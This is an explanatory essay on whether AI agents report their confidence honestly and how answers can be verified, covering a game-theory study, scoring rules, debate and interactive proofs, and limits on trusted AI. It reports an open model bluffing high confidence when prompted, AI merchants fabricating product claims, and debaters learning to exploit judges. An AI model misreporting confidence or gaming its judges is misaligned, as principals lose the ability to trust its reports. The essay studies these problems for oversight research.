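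The theorem depends on excluding equilibria in which the two parties play the final round in a way that is worse for both than another equilibrium. Without that restriction, the principal could reward a low report by trusting the agent in the final round and punish a high one by refusing to delegate, even though delegating would benefit both. Arghal and colleagues give an example where this keeps agents honest, but only because the reward exactly equals the lost fee and the agents don't care what they report.

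Strategic agents don't always bluff in the first of the two rounds, because a failure can cost them the next fee. For simplicity, though, we assume that they always claim high confidence and that every agent finds 60% of tasks easy. What happens to an agent after it claims high confidence then depends on how many agents are honest.

| Share of honest agents | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
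| Above about 65% (*robust*) | Still trusted | Still trusted |
| About 29% to 65% (*fragile*) | Still trusted | Distrusted |
| 25% to about 29% (*exposed*) | Distrusted | Distrusted |

Strategic agents always bluff in the robust region, but in the fragile region their behavior depends on how patient they are. Let κ be the weight the agent gives to the current fee, relative to the next one. Bluffing on a hard task is worth κ + 0.3, because the agent gets the current fee for certain and keeps the principal's trust 30% of the time. Admitting low confidence is worth 1, because it convinces the principal that the agent is honest. So the agent always bluffs if κ is above 0.7.

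A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks. If half of agents are honest, it bluffs on 43% of them in equilibrium, which leaves the principal indifferent about trusting an agent that has failed. The principal then forgives failures just often enough to make the agent indifferent about bluffing. If κ is 0.35, for example, the principal forgives half of them. Making the agent more patient makes the principal more forgiving but doesn't reduce the bluffing. Real people are unlikely to randomise this precisely.

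An agent can also report low confidence to hide that a task is easy. This benefits the agent only if the principal treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one, which can happen only when fewer than half of agents are honest.

### What a language model did

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's role. The principal was a formula. The prompt described the game and the principal's beliefs, and gave the model's true chance of success, either 85% or 15%. Before choosing a report, the model had to state the payoff it expected from each option in each round. The researchers tested 100 combinations of the principal's beliefs and the agent's patience, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

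The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had only a 15% chance of completing, and it reported easy tasks correctly 98% of the time. It exaggerated, as the theorem predicts, but bluffed less than an ideal strategic agent would. When the current fee mattered most and the only equilibrium was to bluff every time, it bluffed on 72% of hard tasks.

When the model's stated expectations favoured one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But those expectations were too pessimistic. When the principal was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance of acceptance at 68% on average. In the robust region, where the next fee was also certain, the model expected less than half of that fee.

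The equilibrium poorly predicted which situations would produce the most bluffing. Across the situations where the index was high enough for trust, the correlation between predicted and actual bluffing rates was only 0.26. In the fragile region, bluffing rose once the agent was impatient enough, as predicted, but it rose about as much in the robust region, where patience shouldn't matter.

The prompt behind the 56% figure told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", explained that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and instructed it to maximise its payoff. Following those instructions shows that the model can play the game, but not that it would lie to a customer unprompted. The model might also behave differently when it recognises an artificial test. The bluffing rate varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions.

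Other experiments suggest that models don't need this much encouragement to be dishonest. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI agents sold expert services to customers who couldn't judge what they needed, and behaved dishonestly by default. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested AI merchants under competitive pressure with several kinds of honesty instruction. When the merchants were trying to win sales, they still fabricated product claims at rates of 43% to 93%. Only a warning that described the penalty to their reputation made a substantial difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

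### Real questions

Arghal and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. They asked each question once on its own and once inside the game, which gave 1,088 comparisons.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
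| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. But almost two-thirds of the increase came from more wrong answers, and the rest, less than four points, came from higher stated confidence. The researchers couldn't explain the drop in accuracy. A long prompt about a game could have distracted the model from the mathematics, in which case the drop would have nothing to do with strategy.

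The smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of a strategic effect. It also matters more to a principal, who could correct for a model that always exaggerated by the same amount. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, which leaves the principal little variation to use in a correction. But the game's prompt also called the model strategic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of the instruction.

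### What exaggeration costs

In the worked example, a principal without an agent gets 6 per task. If all agents were honest, delegating the easy tasks would raise the average to 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. If half the agents always claim high confidence, the average is 6.4, so the principal loses two-thirds of the possible gain. Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help, because the bluffers' reports don't identify the hard tasks and delegating after a high report is still the best choice.

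If no agents are honest, a principal who believes their reports gets 5.6, which is less than the 6 available without an agent. Knowing about the bluffing does help in this case, because the principal can stop delegating.

Arghal and colleagues calculate the same kind of loss using the rates at which gpt-oss-120b bluffed. A principal who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains that honest agents would have provided. Of that loss, 71% comes from missing information, which the principal cannot recover by being more sceptical.

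The 68% loss is an average over a grid of beliefs that the researchers chose. In each case, they set the mix of honest and able agents to match the beliefs. If no agents were honest, the loss would range from 36%, if all were highly able, to 562%, if none were. The researchers measured behaviour only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents always claim high confidence in the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but in a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described it as less able.

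### How much depends on the setup

The principal in the model is myopic: they maximise the payoff from the current task and never delegate just to test the agent. They also can't commit to a policy in advance, although commitment can make a strategic agent report honestly. In the example with equally able agents, half of them honest, suppose the principal could commit to giving no second-round work to an agent that fails in the first round. On a hard task, a strategic agent would still expect κ + 0.3 from bluffing and 1 from honesty. On an easy task, it would expect κ + 0.9 from reporting high confidence and 1 from hiding it. It would therefore report honestly in the first round if κ is between 0.1 and 0.7.

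This policy would earn the principal about 13.6 over the two tasks, compared with about 13.3 in the equilibrium where agents bluff 43% of the time. It isn't an equilibrium in the model, because a principal who knew the first report was honest would have no reason to punish bad luck. But a company could write the rule into its purchasing software. The theorem therefore shows only that honesty fails when principals respond just to their latest beliefs, not that strategic agents can never be kept honest.

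More rounds alone probably wouldn't change the argument, because a failure after a supposedly honest report still looks like bad luck as long as the principal responds only to beliefs about the agent's type. Arghal and colleagues treat the second round as a stand-in for everything that comes later, but they characterise only the two-round game.

People are also unlikely to update their beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, studied the principal's side of the problem and kept the AI's way of reporting uncertainty fixed. In a pilot study with 180 people, giving participants feedback after every case and scoring their own decisions roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, a principal who doesn't delegate gets no feedback about the agent.

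The assumption that the agent gets a fee for every delegated task fits a developer who charges per job. It fits a flat subscription less well, because extra work costs the developer money. The fee goes to the developer rather than the model, so it can affect the model's reports only through training or instructions. This effect could be unintended. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) argues that companies already have clear incentives to optimise models for sales, votes and attention. Training on people's approval could likewise reward a confident tone if people tend to prefer it.

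### Cheap talk

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it costs nothing and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose preferred action differs somewhat from the receiver's. They proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (The original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected without changing the theorem.)

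Suppose an AI knows the right budget for a project, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100,000, and always wants the client to spend £10,000 more than that. The client can't believe an exact figure, because the AI would add £10,000 to it. But the AI can credibly report whether the right budget is above or below £30,000. The client then spends the average of the reported range, which is £65,000 if the report is "above" and £15,000 if it is "below". When the right budget is exactly £30,000, the AI wants the client to spend £40,000, which is halfway between those amounts, so it has no preference between them. It prefers £65,000 when the right budget is higher and £15,000 when it is lower, so it has no reason to lie about which range the budget is in. If the AI wanted the client to spend £25,000 extra, it couldn't credibly reveal anything.

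There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, points out that no other kind of equilibrium exists when the sender always wants the same one of two actions. A strategic agent in the final round of the Confidence Game always wants the principal to delegate, so its reports would be worthless if the principal knew that it was strategic. They carry information only because the principal can't rule out that the agent is honest. In the first round, concern for its reputation can also restrain a strategic agent.

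### Paying for accurate forecasts

Another approach is to pay the agent according to a *proper scoring rule*, which gives it the highest expected payment when it reports its true chance of success. One such rule, based on the Brier score, pays 1 minus the squared error of the report. If the true chance is *p*, reporting *q* reduces the expected payment by (*q* − *p*)² compared with reporting *p*. An agent with a 30% chance of success would therefore lose 0.36 on average by claiming 90%.

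That isn't enough if the claim also brings in a fee of 1. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relatives own a banquet hall. The forecaster can exaggerate the chance of rain so that the mayor moves a ceremony indoors. Boutilier proves that the mayor can restore honesty by adjusting the payment to cancel the forecaster's interest in the decision, but the mayor must know how large that interest is. If the mayor knows it only roughly, the forecaster's exaggeration and the mayor's loss are still limited.

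A principal can also accept exaggeration and adjust for it. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that gains both from an accurate report and from approval to act. If the score above is multiplied by 25 and the fee stays at 1, an agent with a 70% chance of success would lose 25 × 0.2² = 1 by claiming 90%, exactly what it gains from the fee. An agent with a lower chance would lose more than the fee by claiming 90%. A principal who delegates only after reports of at least 90% will therefore get exactly the agents whose true chance is at least 70%. The principal's decisions are as good as if every report were true, even though many are false. However, the principal has to know how much the agent values approval relative to its score.

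These schemes score every forecast against an outcome, including forecasts that led the principal not to delegate. That works for the weather, but often nobody can observe what would have happened if the principal had chosen differently. Suppose an AI knows that repair A works 60% of the time and repair B 5% of the time. The principal always picks the repair with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. An honest AI can expect a score of 0.76. If it instead says that A never works, the principal will choose B and never test the lie about A. The AI can then expect a score of about 0.95, because B's failure is easy to predict.

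According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general: no scoring rule that treats outcomes symmetrically lets a principal reliably identify and take the best action. A principal can avoid the problem by sometimes choosing an action at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, the principal must then sometimes take an action that is forecast to be worse. That could be unacceptable when choosing a medical treatment.

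Scoring rules can also fail when the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% plus half of whatever probability the AI announces. A forecast of 60% would be accurate, but announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and lowers the AI's expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.20. The AI therefore scores better with a false forecast that also makes the run more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. With more than two outcomes, no rule can guarantee that.

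A simpler contract might be enough for the Confidence Game. Suppose the agent receives 1 if it succeeds, pays 0.5 if it fails, and neither receives nor pays anything if the principal doesn't delegate. In a single round, it expects to lose 0.05 on a hard task and gain 0.85 on an easy one, so it has no reason to lie about either. Only refunding the fee after a failure would not be enough, because bluffing on a hard task would still earn the agent 0.3 on average. The contract uses only the outcomes of delegated tasks, but the principal must be able to recognise a failure, which is much harder when an AI gives plausible but wrong legal advice than when a program crashes.

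## Trusting an answer because it can be checked

Paying an agent by results works only if the principal can recognise a failure. Sometimes the principal can check an answer before acting on it, and then the agent's honesty and ability hardly matter. For example, anyone can accept a solved sudoku from a stranger, because checking the rows, columns and boxes takes a minute. Computer scientists have shown that a checker can verify answers to many problems it could never have solved, and AI safety researchers have tried to extend this kind of checking to problems that depend on human judgement.

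### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

In an *interactive proof*, introduced in 1985, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* that a claim is true. Suppose a taster claims that two bottles contain different wines, but they taste the same to you. You secretly toss a coin to choose a bottle, pour a glass from it, and ask the taster which bottle it came from. If the wines are different, a good taster always answers correctly. If they are the same, the taster can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

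*Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover, however clever, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. In the tasting test, you have to trust the coin and the set-up, but you don't have to trust the taster or be able to taste the difference yourself. If one bottle were colder than the other, a cheat could tell them apart by temperature and pass every time.

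Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs let a fast verifier check any computation that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even if running the computation would take exponentially long. The result assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power.

### Models that prove their own answers

A high average score doesn't tell you whether a particular answer is right, as the examiner at the parole hearing found. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train a model to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program *V*. Soundness requires that for every question *x*, every wrong answer *y* and every prover,

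$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y \text{ as the answer to } x] \le s,$$

where *s* is small. If a model convinces such a verifier on a share β of questions, at least β − *s* of its answers must be right.

An accepted answer can be more likely wrong than right. Suppose *s* is 1% and an AI gets 999 out of 1,000 very hard questions wrong. The verifier might accept about ten wrong answers and only one right one. Repeating the test with fresh random choices solves this by making *s* as small as the user likes.

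Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. It is easy to check that 6 divides both. The equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 proves that no larger number does, because any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6.

| Training | Answers that were right | Answers the model proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
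| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then trial and error with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples of accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last model was right slightly less often than the first, but its user can tell which answers to rely on because a sound verifier rejects the wrong ones. The verifier also rejects right answers to about 2.6% of questions.

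The paper also proves that training on accepted proofs will eventually produce a model that can prove nearly all its answers. The theorem assumes that training can't get stuck at a local optimum, which is not generally true of neural networks. The number of training examples needed grows with the square of the proof's length.

The person using such a model only has to run the verifier, but someone must first write it and prove that it is sound. That requires an exact definition of a right answer. Other kinds of proof don't need this definition, but they establish less. For instance, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference", which certifies that a particular model produced an output. It would show that a company had secretly used a cheaper model, but not that an answer was wrong.

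### Questions that need human judgement

Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, one of which would ruin the client, and only a lawyer can judge whether a clause is harmful. A lawyer who reads 100 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding the ruinous one. Theorists model the lawyer as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Shamir's theorem fails when a computation can consult an oracle, because the conclusion may depend on every answer the oracle gives.

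Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single AI can still prove its conclusion if the task is *robust*, meaning that changing a small share of the human judgements would not change the conclusion. If a false conclusion requires at least 1% of the claimed judgements to be false, about 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The full protocol is more complicated, because the AI must also prove that it asked the right questions. In its most efficient version, the number of judgements needed also depends on the 1%, not on the size of the task. Checking a contract that could contain a single ruinous clause isn't a robust task, so this method can't protect the client.

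A second AI can point a lawyer to a harmful clause in a contract, so that the lawyer has to read only that clause. This is the idea behind *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which one wins.

The original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption for the honest debater. In one version of the protocol, debater A claims that a computation of a million steps ends in "yes", and states the computation's state at the halfway point. Debater B picks the half that contains a mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the verifier checks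 it.

A stronger version adds *cross-examination*, in which the verifier can question separate copies of each AI that can't communicate. One AI writes out the whole argument, the other points to a mistake, and the verifier checks only that part. For any task of *T* steps, the theorem guarantees that the honest debater wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs time proportional to at most *T* log *T*, only slightly more than the task itself takes. The number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows.

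The theorem requires the person to answer the disputed question correctly. It also assumes that careful people with enough time could check the entire written argument, and that the debaters can predict what people would say at each step. Human judgements define the right answer, so the ruinous clause counts as harmless if everyone would wrongly approve it.

In another version, human answers can vary. Suppose A leaves a study out of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a serious flaw in it. If B objects, the verifier asks many people and compares the result with A's prediction. The number of answers needed depends on *K*, which limits how sensitive the conclusion is to people's answers. If every probability of a human "yes" changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most *K* points.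 Even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. Better constants would reduce that figure, but a constant number of answers can still be very large.

Developers would use these human judgements during training. Once the AI is in use, the principal would accept A's answer unless B objects, without asking a human judge. The principal would then be relying on B to have learned to find and report mistakes.

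### Flaws that nobody can find

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where. Suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Debater A claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none contains a factor. The honest debater, B, knows that at least one of these statements is false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. B has to guess which range to challenge, and almost certainly loses.

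This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it came up in experiments with debate. The 2023 theorem avoids it by making A write out every step, which A could not do here because it would have to list every possible factor. But the same rule excludes honest arguments too long to write out in full.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes B's job. The prover, A, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but B, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a subclaim and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge, and A is rewarded in proportion to the size of any error it correctly identified.

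Suppose A's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. B gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If A picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. A can expect to gain only if it knows something about where the flaw is.

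The general proof shows that B can always find probabilities that A can't distinguish from the truth, by repeatedly testing its estimates against A's own strategy and correcting them. The computing power this requires is modest compared with A's if each claim has only a few subclaims. But with *q* subclaims, it grows in proportion to

$$q \times 2^{3q},$$

which is more than ten billion when *q* is 10, so even ten subclaims at once would be impractical.

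A dishonest B could use the same trick against a true argument, by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol therefore protects only *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being overturned, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each step could overturn the conclusion.

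If the argument has *d* levels of subclaims, the main theorem guarantees that

$$\text{an honest prover's payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \text{any prover's average payoff} \le \frac{\text{share of right answers}}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

The first guarantee covers nearly all questions, provided the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and the argument is stable. The second needs neither condition, so an unstable argument can keep the principal from getting a true answer but doesn't help a dishonest prover. But η has to be smaller than the honest reward, and the computation B needs grows with 1/η². With ρ = 4 and five levels, the reward is 1/4,096, which multiplies that computation by about 17 million.

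The person has to judge only the last, smallest question, but again must judge it correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### Checkers who make mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human error. A person checks one detail of an AI's claim at a time, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks pass. Suppose a false claim has at most a 51% chance of passing each check, and a true one has a 97% chance because the AI or the person sometimes makes a mistake. Seven checks keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 1%, but reject up to 19% of true claims. Twenty checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to about one in 700,000, but reject up to 46% of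 true claims.

Someone also has to justify the 51%. In the paper's example, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing requirements at random. If there is one conflict among 200 requirements, each check has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The organiser would need about 600 random checks to be 95% sure of finding the conflict, so checking all 200 requirements would be quicker.

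The assumption that people judge small steps reliably is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate with human judges

Most experiments test something much simpler than the protocols in the theorems. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison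 group, a single AI argued for one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views.

| Study | What judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI arguing | 51.3% | 48.8% |
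| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | One AI arguing | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both studies. The 2026 result is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests, because the debate group happened to start 10 points behind the other group and finished only 9 points ahead. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, so the final 9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The 10-point gap in the COVID-19 study is stronger evidence.

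Judges who reported at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample. Combining several people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

These judges were far less reliable than the theorems require. But they had to weigh a whole debate, while the judge in the theorems only has to settle one small question, so the results don't show how well people would do under the formal protocols. They still suggest that a person who reads two AI systems arguing and picks the more convincing one should remain quite unsure that the choice is right.

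Debates didn't reliably help when a weaker AI replaced the person as judge. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading them, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe two recent attempts to train models through debate. One reduced *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The other improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

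### Proofs about AI systems in the world

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro want guarantees that don't depend on a human judge. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they proposed that AI systems should write software together with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and that secure hardware should run only software that has a valid proof. A proof checker can be a short, simple program, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. They argued that this was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

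Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and detects anyone within 1.2 metres. Its stopping distance is 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre, so a proof can show that it will never hit a person standing still. On a wet floor that halves its braking, it needs 2 metres to stop and hits them. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the brakes is false.

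Proponents reply that a model can include uncertainty and need not describe everything. An engineer could assume only that the robot decelerates by at least 1 metre per second squared, and limit its speed to 1.5 metres per second. It would then stop within 1.13 metres on either floor. Designers can also choose systems simple enough to verify, even though no method can settle every question about what an arbitrary program will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple and others, acknowledges that guarantees hold only relative to a world model, and calls for an explicit model that people can examine.

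This answer works well for the robot, because the proof replaces a vague question about whether the robot is safe with specific questions about brakes and sensors, which engineers can test. It is much weaker for the dangers that worry people most. Proving that an AI could never help create a pathogen would require a model of which molecules harm the human body, and proving that it could never manipulate anyone would require a model of people. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have accurate enough models, or measurements to put into them. A capable AI with bad aims might also look for situations that the model leaves out.

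### A proof from an author nobody has to trust

This gap nearly disappears in mathematics, because the claim is about objects with exact definitions. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with *n*. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found the proof on 16 October and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day.

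Readers can run the Lean check themselves, so they don't need to know whether the model is honest, well calibrated or aligned with their values. They still have to trust Lean and read a few definitions, though not the whole proof, to confirm that the formal statement contradicts the hypothesis. This confirmation matters because the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time limit than the paper does, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, though it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) adds that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

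Hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis, often to prove that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. Checking all the proofs by machine would not have revealed that the hypothesis was false.

A checked proof may also leave people without the understanding they wanted. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would much rather a human had made the discovery and could explain the thinking behind it.

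### Questions without a check

Few everyday questions are defined as exactly as 3-SAT. Nobody can write a verifier for whether to accept a job, whether a eulogy has the right tone or whether a parent would be happier in a care home. A forecast of next year's house prices can eventually be checked, but too late for someone who has to buy now.

Many other answers can be partly checked, because it is usually easier to confirm that something exists than that nothing better does. A traveller can confirm an £80 flight by opening the booking page, but confirming that no cheaper flight exists means searching everywhere. A second AI with a reason to find a cheaper flight would help, as in debate, but its failure to find one would prove little if it searched the same places as the first. A lawyer can look up every case that an AI cites, but would find it much harder to notice that the AI has left out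 the one case that would lose the argument.

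## Proofs that a trusted AI must leave some questions unanswered

People could safely rely on an AI whose answers nobody can check if it answered only when it was sure to be right and otherwise said "I don't know". Several theorems show that such a system must sometimes decline to answer questions that people find easy. Alan Turing expressed this idea in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

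Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that an accurate AI system that people trust can't have human-level reasoning. The system can either answer a question or abstain. It is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer, so a system that always abstains is accurate. People *trust* the system if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

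Trust here is an all-or-nothing belief, so a doctor who thinks an AI is right 99.9% of the time does not trust it in this sense. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict. An AI that always abstained on one easy problem would fail it, even if it outperformed people at everything else.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten will stop, but one that starts at one and adds one until it reaches zero will run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, for any given program, whether it will stop. Running the program may not answer this, since a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right answer in every case.

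Panigrahy and Sharan adapt Turing's argument to systems that can abstain. Let *A* be an AI that always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. They construct a program, *G*, that works as follows.

1. Run *A* on the code of *G* to find out whether *G* stops.
2. If *A* answers "yes", loop forever.
3. If *A* answers anything else, stop.

If *A* answers "yes", *G* loops forever and the answer is false. If *A* answers "no", *G* stops, and that answer is false too. An accurate *A* must therefore answer "don't know", after which *G* stops. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can use this reasoning to prove that *G* stops, but *A* can't answer "yes" without making that answer false.

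This simple case doesn't really need trust, because a sceptic can run *G* and watch it stop. *A* can't run *G* to the end before *A* itself finishes, because running *G* includes running *A* on *G*.

Trust matters in the general proof, which also covers systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever. The new program, *G*′, takes a program *P* and a transcript *T* as input, and the question is whether *G*′ stops on every input. If *T* is a genuine record of *A* concluding that *P* always stops, *G*′ runs *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise *G*′ stops immediately.

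If *A* is accurate, every program it approves stops, so *G*′ always stops too. Suppose *A* approved *G*′, and someone gave *G*′ its own code and the transcript of that approval. The output would have to equal "Not" followed by itself, which is impossible, so *G*′ would never stop on that input and the approval would be false. An accurate *A* therefore has no chance of approving *G*′.

Nobody can run *G*′ on infinitely many inputs, so the person has to assume that *A* is accurate. But saying that *G*′ always stops is little more than saying that *A*'s approvals are reliable, which the person already assumed. If *A* isn't accurate, the conclusion may be false. A second AI system could reach the same conclusion from the same assumption. *A* itself can't safely make that assumption, for much the same reason that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't prove that everything it proves is true.

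Similar programs exist for other tasks. For example, a program could run *A* to check whether the program itself is harmless, delete the user's files if the answer is "yes", and otherwise do nothing. If *A* is accurate, always finishes and does no harm itself, the program is harmless, but *A* can't certify that it is. A similar problem arises even when the question covers only a limited number of steps. For any number of steps, say a trillion, there is a program with a short proof that it will still be running after that many steps, but an accurate *A* can't confirm this without running for nearly a trillion steps itself.

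### A version for calibrated systems

Complete accuracy is a strict requirement, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are only calibrated. Their Theorem 5.2 states that for any calibrated *A* that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which *A* always abstains.

"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning here. *A* may answer at random. If it answers "halts" in a share *p* of its runs on a program, that program's chance of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to "does not halt" and the program's chance of not halting. Each rule applies only if *A* sometimes gives that answer.

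The program in the proof runs *A* on the program's own code many times and estimates whether *A* answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops forever, and if not, it stops. The estimate has at most a 1% chance of being wrong unless *A* answers "halts" exactly half the time.

| How often *A* answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting |
|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% |
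| Exactly half the time | At most 10% |
| Sometimes, but less than half the time | At least 99% |
| Never | At least 99% |

In each of the first three rows, the two figures differ by at least 40 percentage points, so *A* isn't calibrated. To be calibrated, *A* must therefore never answer "halts", even though the program almost certainly halts. The proof has a small gap, because the definition would still let *A* answer "does not halt" in up to about a quarter of its runs. But *A* still never gives the right answer, so it lacks human-level reasoning.

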